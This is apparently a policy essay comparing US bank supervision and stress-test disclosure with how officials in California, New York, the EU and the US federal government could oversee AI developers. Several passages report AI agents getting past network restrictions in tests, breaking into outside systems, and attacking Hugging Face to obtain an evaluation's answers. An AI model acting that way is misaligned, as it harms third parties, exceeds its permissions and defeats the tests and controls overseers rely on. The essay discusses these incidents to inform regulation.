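Fissel and colleagues describe how bank supervisors can demand more in stages. At a bank with fairly minor problems, the directors may pass a *board resolution* that promises specific fixes by specific dates. A bank with a rating of 3 is more likely to sign a *memorandum of understanding*, which supervisors draft and which, like the resolution, is an informal action.

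A bank with a rating of 4 or 5 can expect a *consent order*, also called a cease-and-desist order. It may contain much the same demands as the memorandum, but it is a formal action, so it is public and courts can enforce it. Agencies can also fine, suspend or remove a bank's directors and managers, and the last step is to close the bank.

Supervisors often take about two years to get from an examination to a formal order, though they can skip the informal stage if the problems are serious. In 2010, more than 12% of the banks that the FDIC supervised were under at least one informal action. Formal actions rose from 23 in 2007 to 245 in 2009.

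Most private pressure on banks probably works because of powers that supervisors have used openly on other banks. Federal agencies took more than 17,000 public enforcement actions between 2000 and 2023, so a bank manager who receives a private request knows roughly what will happen if the bank ignores it, even if the examiner makes no threat.

### Forcing supervisors to act

Supervisors can have these powers and still delay using them. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress tried to limit forbearance with a 1991 law that requires *prompt corrective action*. The law sorts banks by capital and makes supervisors take tougher measures as a bank's capital falls.

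The imaginary bank whose capital ratio fell from 9% to 7.1% after an examination would count as undercapitalised, because the minimum is 8%. It would have to submit a plan for restoring its capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends. If its ratio fell below 6%, supervisors would normally make it sell new shares or merge with another bank, and could order it to replace its managers. Once a bank's equity falls to 2% of its assets, its supervisor generally has 90 days to close it, unless the supervisor and the FDIC agree that something else would work better.

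This makes it harder for a supervisor to give a failing bank one more year. But only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had first received a prompt corrective action order. Correia and colleagues suggest that many banks became critically short of capital only just before they failed, partly because they had been slow to report their losses. The rule depends on reported capital, so it can't help much when the reports are wrong. It also did nothing at Silicon Valley Bank, whose official ratios stayed above the minimum.

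Officials who oversee AI have no capital ratio on which to base such a rule, but they could base one on events instead. For example, a law could say that if an agent breaks into an outside system, the developer must pause that type of test until it has found the cause and shown officials the fix. The rule would apply even if people disagreed about how dangerous the model was. But it would also give companies another reason not to look closely at their logs, so it would work best alongside inspections or required monitoring.

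### What AI officials can do

Laws in California and New York rely mostly on fines. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a required report, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

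The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could face a fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation is about $1 million.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to make developers reduce a serious risk, to restrict the sale of a model in the EU, or to have it withdrawn. Before using these powers, it can hold what the AI Act calls a structured dialogue with the company and make any resulting promises legally binding. This is fairly close to how a bank supervisor moves from a private agreement to an order.

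| Power | US bank supervisors | European Commission | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate repairs in private | Board resolution or memorandum of understanding | Structured dialogue | No formal procedure |
| Order repairs | Consent order | Yes, including measures against a serious systemic risk | No |
| Limit the business | Can restrict growth, dividends and activities | Can restrict a model's sale in the EU | No |
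| Remove managers | Yes | No | No |
| Fine the company | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Stop the activity | Can close the bank | Can have a model withdrawn or recalled | No |

The missing steps matter most when a company has done nothing that clearly breaks the law. Suppose a developer truthfully tells California in a quarterly summary that its agents keep getting past network restrictions during tests. The official reading it might want the company to pause overnight tests until it has better monitoring. A bank examiner in a similar position could send a supervisory finding, and the bank would know that an order might follow. The California official can ask for the pause, but SB 53 doesn't penalize the company for refusing unless it is also breaking its own framework.

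The Commission could restrict sales, which would hurt a company that wants to sell a model in Europe but wouldn't stop it from using an unreleased model internally.

### The inquiries of 2026

The Commission may soon find out how far its powers reach. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including whether any victims were in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

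Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission, which has the strongest powers over AI developers, may be unable to use them on internal research, where the worst incidents of the year took place.

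In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using consumer protection law, which is much older than the AI industry. On 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and also covers marketing and privacy policies, according to an anonymous source cited in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

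The FTC can therefore get internal documents and sworn testimony that California's Office of Emergency Services can't demand. It could also obtain something like a bank supervisor's consent order. The agency often settles cases with an order that lasts 20 years, and a company that breaks the order can face large fines. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

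The FTC mainly looks at whether companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. It could ask whether a developer's marketing exaggerated the safety of its products, but it would have a harder time using the same law to decide how many engineers should watch an internal hacking test.

OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed agent break-ins before either agency sent its demands. OpenAI had also done so before California's attorney general sued it in November. No one outside government knows of an AI investigation that began with a confidential report. Such cases could exist, but so far the visible pressure on developers has followed publicity.

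### Shutdown powers

The federal government has already forced AI models offline without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

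The controls, which were designed to keep technology away from foreigners, got a quick response but also cut off American customers whom the order didn't cover. Like the early Comptrollers of the Currency, officials had a drastic power but few milder ones.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a power for such emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in some emergencies, including a loss of control, and a company that ignored the order could have to pay up to $20 million a day. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to build in a way to shut them down, or pay up to $2 million a day. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early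 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California may move faster. In November a state agency published recommendations it had developed with four outside experts, whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed after the summer's cyberattacks. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set mandatory safety standards for every AI company, and independent organisations would test models during training and development and after release. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

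According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), companies would have to report more kinds of incident and would have 48 hours to report critical ones, down from 15 days. The state would license the organisations that test models and might choose which one tests each company. Companies now choose their own evaluators, and Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told state senators that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

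The shutdown power has attracted the most attention, but it would have done little against the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already stopped OpenAI's agents when OpenAI discovered on 20 July that they were responsible. Before the attack, officials would probably have hesitated to order a shutdown just because some agents had reached the internet without permission. An order to pause unmonitored hacking tests would have been much easier to justify in June, and might have prevented the break-in.

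Officials may be reluctant to use a shutdown power even when they should, because shutting down a model that millions of people use at work would bring immediate complaints. If a regulator had already ordered the company to make smaller fixes, it would have more evidence to justify a shutdown, and the company would have had more chances to avoid one.

Under another of California's proposals, the state could cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This is more like the limits that supervisors put on a weak bank's growth. Lost Coast Outpost reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could check that number against a company's records and set a level above which extra safeguards or a pause became compulsory, much as a low capital ratio triggers action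 at a bank. The number wouldn't measure danger very well, because a more efficient method could achieve the same progress with less computing power. Officials would therefore have to keep revising the limit.

These are still only recommendations. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Until that happens, a state official who reads something alarming in a quarterly summary will have to rely mainly on persuasion.

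## What the publication of bank stress tests shows

An official who can't order a company to fix a problem might still be able to tell the public about it. Bank supervisors seldom do this, but *stress tests* are a large exception. Every June the Federal Reserve publishes an estimate of how much each of the largest American banks would lose in a severe recession and how much capital it would have left. American supervisors first published such results in 2009 and European supervisors followed in 2010, so there is a fairly long record of what happens when officials reveal what they know about particular banks.

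Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* explains that a stress test combines a *scenario* with *models*. The scenario sets the path of variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and the models use these to estimate losses on mortgages, business loans and other assets. The Federal Reserve uses 21 models and follows each bank through nine quarters of an imaginary recession. Until 2025, it mostly published banks' results while keeping the details of the models secret.

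### Why publishing results can do harm

When stress test results are published, creditors can avoid lending to weak banks, and a bank that expects bad publicity has a reason to take less risk. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, conclude that publishing results is beneficial overall because it makes the financial system more stable. But they also warn that a bank's managers may make bad decisions in order to pass and that investors may overreact to the news. Traders may also do less research of their own, which would leave supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

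Publishing stress test results can also do less obvious harm by making it harder for banks to share risks. Suppose two farmers agree in spring to share their harvests, because each is equally likely to lose a crop to hail. If a perfect forecast had shown beforehand whose field the hail would hit, the lucky farmer would have refused the deal. The forecast would have saved no crops and left the other farmer ruined. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Jack Hirshleifer. Banks also spread risks among themselves, as Smith School of Business' *Stress tests* points out, and they can't easily do so once everyone knows which of them will lose.

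*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) studies how much a regulator should reveal when disclosure has this drawback. In a simplified example of the trade-off, ten banks each need to raise 1 from investors to stay open. A good bank is worth 1.3 to investors and a bad one 0.7. Investors know how many banks of each kind there are but can't tell them apart, so they will fund a group of banks only if its members are worth at least 1 on average.

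| | Regulator reveals nothing | Regulator identifies every bank | Regulator announces a "pass" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six good banks, four bad** | Average 1.06; investors fund all ten | Investors fund six | Unnecessary, since all ten already have funding |
| **Four good banks, six bad** | Average 0.94; investors fund none | Investors fund four | Four good and four bad banks average 1.00; investors fund eight |

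When most of the ten banks are good, all of them stay open if the regulator reveals nothing, but four close if it reveals everything. When most are bad, all ten close if it reveals nothing, so it has to reveal something. Announcing a pass group that includes four of the bad banks can keep twice as many open as identifying every bank would. An earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper also concludes that a regulator should reveal nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times.

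The regulator doesn't have to deceive investors, because they know that half of the banks in the pass group are bad. But if it passed a fifth bad bank, the average would fall to 0.97 and investors would fund none of the nine.

The example also assumes that the bad banks are worth keeping open. Investors lose 0.3 on each bad bank and make it back on a good one, so the bad bank's survival must benefit someone else, such as borrowers who would otherwise lose their credit. That is plausible for a bank that is temporarily short of money, but less so for an insolvent one, since Correia and colleagues found that banks with lenient examiners cost the FDIC more when they failed.

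Real banks come in more than two kinds, and Goldstein and Leitner find that the best rule can then be quite complicated. In some cases it would give a weaker bank a better grade than a stronger one, which a regulator would probably struggle to justify to the stronger bank.

### What happened in 2009, 2010 and 2011

In early 2009 the United States roughly matched the second row of the table. Investors couldn't tell how much each large bank would lose on mortgages, so they assumed the worst. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve tested 19 large institutions against a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and found that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital.

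Some people worried that publishing the results would start a panic. Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, favoured publication and saw a small chance of a run and a much larger chance that markets would be somewhat better informed. According to a newspaper report that Hennessey discusses, regulators planned to give the banks their results privately and ask them to keep them secret for ten days. Hennessey doubted that the results would stay secret that long.

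No panic followed the announcement in May. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that bank shares recovered afterwards and that nine of the ten institutions raised private money within the six months allowed. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, considers the test remarkably successful.

The success is harder to interpret because the government had also promised to support the banks. Anyone who read that a bank was short of capital knew that public money was available if private investors refused to invest. Barr thinks this backstop played a big role. The government was supporting the banks in other ways too, and the recession ended that summer, so the test can't account for the whole recovery. The episode shows that officials can publish bad news about banks when they have a remedy ready, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen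 without one.

Europe's first tests missed some weak banks. In July 2010, supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but that November Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. In July 2011, supervisors tested 90 banks and failed eight. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably but needed a government rescue that October.

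Better Markets' *The Federal Reserve Must Strike the Right Balance* (2018) calls the early European tests "no-stress" stress tests and argues that European tests still had little credibility years later. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial rules, but few people would defend the early tests. They gave little weight to the risk that a European government would default on its bonds, which many investors feared most. Investors stopped believing the regulator's description of the banks that passed, so a pass did little to reassure them.

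Publication still had some value in Europe because in 2011 supervisors released detailed figures for each bank, including how much it had lent to each government. An analyst who thought the test was too mild could use these figures to estimate Dexia's losses on Greek and Italian bonds under harsher assumptions. Announcing only that Dexia had passed would have been worse than announcing nothing.

### Did investors learn anything?

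Researchers usually answer this question with an *event study*. They estimate how much the overall market would have moved a bank's share price on a given day, and subtract that from the actual change. The difference is called the abnormal return. If investors already knew a test's results, the abnormal return should be close to zero when officials publish them.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied the 19 institutions in the American test of 2009. Investors had largely worked out which of them would be short of capital, but not by how much. When a bank's shortfall was larger than investors seemed to expect, its shares did worse. This suggests that investors learned mainly from the size of each shortfall and would have learned little from a list of passes and fails alone.

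In *Supervisors as Information Producers*, Petrella and Resti (2013) found that investors couldn't predict the results of the 2011 European stress test and reacted when they came out. Although the test was poor, investors could learn from the figures about each bank without accepting the supervisors' judgement that it was safe.

If one bank's shares rise 3% on good news and another's fall 3% on bad news, the average abnormal return in an ordinary event study is zero, even though investors learned something about both banks. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, therefore measured the size of price movements regardless of direction. Across several rounds of American tests, they found larger movements and heavier trading when the Federal Reserve published results. The effects seemed stronger at riskier banks and those with more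 debt.

They also found no sign that publication had discouraged investors from doing their own research, one of the costs Goldstein and Sapra describe. But Heitz and Wheeler, in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures*, call it an open empirical question whether publication has this effect.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) cites nine studies, including these three, as evidence that published results affect share prices and the cost of insuring a bank's debt. But a change in price shows only that investors thought they had learned something, not that the results were accurate or that the banks became safer. The Federal Reserve also cites research on European tests that attributes reductions in banks' risk-taking more to supervisors' scrutiny than to publication. The two effects are difficult to separate because a bank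 with bad published results can usually also expect more attention from its supervisors.

In June 2020 the Federal Reserve planned to publish only combined results for a special test of how banks would cope with the pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, warned that this would backfire because disclosure was the main point of a stress test. The evidence from 2009 supports them, at least for a crisis in which investors already suspect every bank, because investors can't identify the weak banks from combined results.

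### Why keep the models secret?

Publishing the models, unlike publishing the results, shows banks how they will be tested. This matters a great deal to banks because, since 2020, the results have set part of a large bank's legal capital requirement, called the *stress capital buffer*. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% at the worst point of the test's imaginary recession, and its planned dividends over a year equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the sum of the fall and the dividends, 3.5%, which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. If the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer comes to $17.5 billion.

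A bank that knows the models can reduce its predicted loss without reducing its risk. For example, it might have $50 billion to lend to owners of offices or warehouses, where either kind of loan would actually lose 10% in a bad recession. If the model predicts a loss of 10% on offices but only 6% on warehouses, the bank can cut its predicted loss from $5 billion to $3 billion by lending to warehouse owners. If every bank does the same, the whole banking system becomes exposed to a fall in warehouse prices.

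Some banks have gamed the tests. Barr recalls that in the late 2010s, some bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely, and at some banks they reduced the predicted losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little real protection, since a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and they would have become prohibitively expensive as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. The details of the models were still secret when the banks did this, so secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, though it does make it harder.

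Secrecy can also discourage useful lending. A bank that doesn't know how harshly the test will treat loans to small manufacturers may buy government bonds instead, even if the loans would be good for the economy. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) weighs this lost investment against the danger that banks will game the test. It shows that a regulator can prevent the loss by making the test easier. Even so, some disclosure may be better than none, for example if a capital shortfall would not do much harm. The regulator could tell banks only whether its estimate of an asset's risk is above or below a certain level.

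This result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how much the Federal Reserve should disclose. The hedges, however, are a real example of gaming. As evidence of harm from secrecy, the Federal Reserve cites research that uncertainty about regulation can make banks lend less, but that research is about uncertainty over rules in general.

According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra recommend keeping the models secret so that banks don't "study to the test", but publishing each bank's exposures in detail, by type of asset, country and maturity. This would provide many of the benefits of openness, since investors could see whether a bank had arranged its business to pass.

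### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The Federal Reserve, by contrast, has moved toward disclosing its stress-test models. It used to provide only a broad description of them. In 2019 it began publishing some equations and showing how the models would treat imaginary portfolios of loans, but it still held back much of the detail, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains. Bank trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that a process that sets capital requirements should be open to public comment. The Federal Reserve announced the same month that it would disclose the models.

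In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models, along with the reasons for its choices. It also proposed to ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. To make gaming harder, it would test each bank's balance sheet as of 30 September, before the year's scenarios came out, instead of 31 December. The figures would be three months older, but a bank could no longer rearrange its loans after reading the scenarios. It could still study the models and rearrange its loans in time for the following September.

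Waller (2025) supported the change in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, and said that it would improve accountability, build confidence in the fairness of the process and bring in useful criticism of the models. Kupiec had complained in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders could not check whether secret models were accurate. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to lend and plan with more confidence if they can predict their capital requirements.

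Guynn argues in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing* that much of what officials call gaming is indistinguishable from compliance. If the speed limit is 75 and most drivers go at 74.9, they are obeying the law. The argument is fair for a bank that gives up a risky business because the test penalises it, but less convincing for the recession hedges, which changed the banks' test results much more than their risk.

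ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman complained of volatile results and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process". The complaint about appeals seems a little strong, because Goldman Sachs had won an appeal in 2024. Still, a bank can argue its case better if it can see the equation that produced its result.

Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) makes ten objections, including gaming. Barr argued that banks will complain about models that overestimate their losses but not about models that underestimate them, so public comments will tend to push capital requirements down. Banks may also copy the official models and invest less in their own, so they would all miss the same dangers. Having to consult the public before each important change could leave the test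 out of date. Barr's earlier speech gives the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, whose stress tests became formulaic before 2008 and failed to capture their growing risks.

In its proposal, the Federal Reserve accepted that most of these drawbacks were real but judged that the benefits justified them. Barr pointed out that the Federal Reserve hadn't tried to estimate how much banks' capital would fall if they gamed the tests. He also objected that it had published the models before asking for comment on whether it should. If the comments had shown that disclosure was a mistake, the Federal Reserve could not have made the models secret again.

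Some early evidence supports Barr's concern about leniency. Barr estimated that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected a revised model of banks' revenue to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

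The first consultation on the scenarios also attracted little interest. The Federal Reserve counted five comments on the 2026 scenarios. Academics and other critics may comment more once they have had time to study the models. But if banks and their trade associations submit most of the comments every year, consultation will make the Federal Reserve more accountable to banks than to anyone else.

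In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented and objected that changes to the models had made that year's test milder. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that in June the largest banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. This headline result doesn't show whether the banks had become stronger or the test had become easier.

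The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They are much the same as the proposals. *The Federal Reserve passes stress test reform by 6 votes to 1* (Bao, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's results over two years from 2028. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to roughly halve yearly changes in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Nobody will be able to check that for several years, and a real recession would be the best test.

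Barr would have preferred to separate the stress test from the capital requirement. Ordinary rules, open to public comment, would set the requirement. The Federal Reserve would keep its models and scenarios secret, change them whenever it liked, and continue to publish each bank's results. Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called this poor policy and inconsistent with the law. Barr admits that it would also make capital requirements less sensitive to differences between banks. Its advantage is that it would keep the legal rule open and the test hard to predict.

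### What AI officials could publish

The theoretical case for keeping banks' results secret mostly doesn't apply to AI developers. Suppose six of ten developers control their agents carefully and four don't, and nobody outside can tell them apart. As in the banking example, secrecy helps all ten keep their customers and investors. Investors who fund all ten banks lose on the bad ones and gain on the good ones, but if a careless developer's agents break into a hospital, the hospital gets no share of the other developers' profits. Secrecy doesn't protect the hospital, and it helps keep the careless developer in business.

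Developers can insure one another against the cost of a lawsuit, and disclosure could make that harder, as it does for banks. But an insurer that knew which developers were careless could charge them more, which would give them a reason to improve. Cheaper insurance for developers is also a poor reason to keep the public ignorant of a danger they are creating.

Publishing AI test results might also achieve less than publishing bank test results. A company with $10 million in a weak bank could lose most of it, so it has a strong reason to follow the bank's test results. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model may fall on people who don't use it, and some customers will prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Investors would probably care about poor safety results mainly if they expected lawsuits, new rules or lost sales. Publication may therefore be more effective at informing legislators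 and companies like Hugging Face, which could check their own systems after reading that another company's agents had been escaping.

The European tests show the risk of announcing that a model has "passed". Like Dexia, an AI developer could do well on every test and still have a serious problem that officials didn't test for, such as agents that keep finding ways onto the internet.

It would be more useful for officials to publish what they tested, which version of the model they used, how long they spent on it and whether its safeguards were switched on. Outside experts could then judge how much weight to give the result. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, predicts that disclosure is best when the regulator's own stress-test model is relatively inaccurate, as tests of AI certainly are. The prediction depends partly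 on how leniency affects the price of banks' debt, so it may not hold for AI, but it is a reason not to wait for better tests before publishing anything.

The argument against publishing the test itself is stronger for AI than for banks. A bank has to move real money to exploit a flaw in the Federal Reserve's models, whereas a developer only has to train its model on the questions. If officials publish 500 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, the developer can teach it to refuse all 500, and it may still answer dangerous requests that are not on the list. The developer might also do this by accident, because questions posted online can end up in training data. Officials could not take the questions back once they were published, as Barr said of the Federal Reserve's models.

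A model may also look for the answers without its developer's encouragement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to an evaluation. Officials would therefore have to protect a secret test from both the models taking it and the companies that build them.

AI officials could borrow the Federal Reserve's idea of fixing what they test before revealing how they will test it. They could take a copy of a model, test it, publish some of the questions afterwards and write new ones for the next model. Outsiders could then judge whether the old questions were sensible, and developers would gain little from studying them. But good questions take experts a long time to write, and officials would keep needing new ones. Some questions, such as detailed ones about making a pathogen, could never be published. A few outside scientists could check those in confidence, which would partly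 answer Kupiec's complaint.

Unlike a bank's projected losses in a recession, the results of an AI test could sometimes help someone hurt other people. If the public learned that a widely available model gives good advice on growing a particular virus, anyone who wanted to grow it would know which model to use. Officials would have a good reason to hold back such a result until the developer had fixed the safeguards or withdrawn the model. If people can download the model and run it on their own computers, the developer may be unable to do either, and officials would have to weigh the need to warn others against the risk of drawing attention to the model.

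But few results are that sensitive, and officials can often publish a result without the details that would help an attacker, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

How much officials must reveal about a test should also depend on what happens to a developer that fails it. CAISI's tests are voluntary and don't set any legal limits, so a developer has little reason to complain about secret questions. That would change if California adopted the recommendations to make testing compulsory and let the state shut down a model, because a developer could then reasonably ask why its product was off the market. A developer that didn't know what would count as a failure might also remove useful abilities as a precaution, for example by making a model refuse most questions about viruses, including those from vaccine researchers. Losing those abilities would be much like the lost lending that worries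 Leitner and Williams.

A law based on Barr's proposal could state publicly what a model must not do, such as give a beginner enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, and what evidence would justify an order. The test questions would stay secret, but a developer whose model failed could appeal to an independent panel and show why the result was wrong. Developers would probably still sue to get the questions, as the banks sued to get the stress-test models, so legislators should write the secrecy and the right of appeal into the law before the first model fails.

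## What happens when enforcement actions and ratings are published

Unlike the Federal Reserve's stress test results, which show how officials think a bank would cope with a recession, a published enforcement order shows what officials did about a bank already in trouble. The public can then judge the officials as well as the bank. Until August 1989, American bank regulators generally kept even legally binding orders secret. Congress then required them to publish the orders, and researchers have compared how regulators behaved before and after.

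### The law of 1989

In 1985, the year after the expensive failure of a large bank, Continental Illinois, the FDIC had proposed publishing its orders so that depositors could identify risky banks and monitor them. Banks warned of runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters the agency received supported the plan, so it stalled. In 1989, Congress responded to the savings and loan crisis with a law that required the agencies to publish every final order and any later decision to change or end it.

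Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, used this change to study whether regulators act differently when the public can see what they do. For the comparison, they needed to find orders that regulators had kept secret. When a regulator ended an old order after August 1989, it had to publish a notice that named the bank and gave the order's original date. These notices revealed many of the secret orders, as an earlier draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019), explains. The researchers later added some hand-collected orders from 1983 and 1984 from the National Archives, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*.

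The 2019 draft covers only the more severe kinds of order, from 1985 to 1997. It includes 1,105 commercial banks that received such an order and 920 that didn't but were of similar size and in the same counties.

### More orders, sooner

After 1989, regulators issued more orders and stepped in earlier. In the draft, a bank in a given financial condition was five times as likely to receive an order once orders were public. That number is probably too high, because the notices show a secret order only if it was still in force in August 1989. An order that a regulator issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988 is missing, and any missing order makes the increase look bigger than it was. Kleymenova and Tomy think they found most of the orders from the four years before the law changed, because orders usually last two to four years.

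Regulators also paid more attention to problems that outsiders could see. Before the change, a bank at the 75th percentile for the share of assets that had gone bad was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank at the 25th percentile. Afterwards it was 1.75 times as likely. The draft found a larger shift for capital. Well-capitalised banks had been about as likely as poorly capitalised ones to receive an order, but afterwards they were about half as likely.

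Kleymenova and Tomy think regulators were protecting their reputations. If a bank with visibly bad accounts fails, anyone can now look up whether its regulator had acted. The best evidence for this explanation is that in counties with higher news circulation, regulators became 40% more likely to issue an order after 1989 and acted 31% faster. Regulators got the same new powers everywhere, so those powers can't easily explain why their behavior changed more where circulation was higher.

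Acting earlier is mostly good, but relying on public signals has a drawback. Examiners who worry about how their decisions will look may pay less attention to a bank with good accounts and poor controls. Officials who oversee AI could make the same mistake by reacting quickly to an incident in the news while neglecting an alarming quarterly summary that nobody else will read.

The orders also became harder to read. They were 46% longer on average, contained more boilerplate, and required an extra five and a half years of education to understand. Regulators who expect journalists and lawyers to read an order have good reason to write it cautiously, so a longer order isn't necessarily more informative to the public.

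### Depositors left, and weak banks failed sooner

In the 2019 draft, total deposits at banks with public orders fell by 3% to 7% compared with those at banks with secret orders. Uninsured depositors reacted most strongly, and their deposits fell by about a quarter after a public order compared with those at similar banks that had no order. Local newspapers covered only about one order in ten. Deposits fell much further at the banks they covered, but reporters may have chosen the banks in the worst trouble.

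Banks that received public orders also improved. Their capital ratios rose by about one percentage point relative to similar banks without orders, and the quality of their assets got better. Yet they were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks with secret orders had been, and those that failed did so nearly nine months sooner.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Publicity may have pushed the stronger banks to raise capital while leading depositors to withdraw money from the weakest. When the weakest banks fail, they also drop out of the data, which raises the average for the rest.

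It is harder to say whether the earlier failures were a good thing. Correia and colleagues found that closing insolvent banks sooner saved the FDIC money, but a bank that could have recovered may also fail if its depositors leave. The study doesn't show how many of the banks were insolvent and how many could have recovered. It may also exaggerate the difference, because a bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would have had no order to end after August 1989. The records from the National Archives should help with this problem.

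### What else changed

Besides making orders public, the 1989 law gave regulators more resources and allowed larger fines. It also came in the middle of a banking crisis that would have produced more orders anyway. Two years later, Congress required prompt corrective action against banks that were short of capital. The 2019 draft counts orders issued under that later law, although nothing quite like them existed in the 1980s. The 1989 law also applied to all banks at once, so there is no comparison group of similar banks whose orders stayed secret.

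Kleymenova and Tomy tried to address this in several ways. They got similar results when they left out the years just after the crisis and used only 1994 to 1998. They also controlled for each bank's distance from its regulator's office and for the leniency of state regulators. But those measures mostly capture differences between banks, and wouldn't show whether a whole agency had become stricter because it had more money. In the version published through the Federal Reserve, Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) report that their results also held when they examined the savings and loan crisis and competition from savings institutions.

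The newspaper results make it fairly believable that publicity changed what regulators did, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The draft acknowledges that extra resources could explain part of the effect.

### Should regulators publish the ratings too?

A formal order is usually a last resort, so the public learns about a problem only after private pressure has failed. Economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt would tell the public earlier by publishing parts of banks' CAMELS ratings. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings*, they argue that examiners are so afraid of being wrong that they wait too long to lower a rating, until the evidence is overwhelming. Much as in Tarullo's account, examiners expect the bank's managers or their own superiors to challenge them. At a large bank, they may also warn the managers more than once before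 acting.

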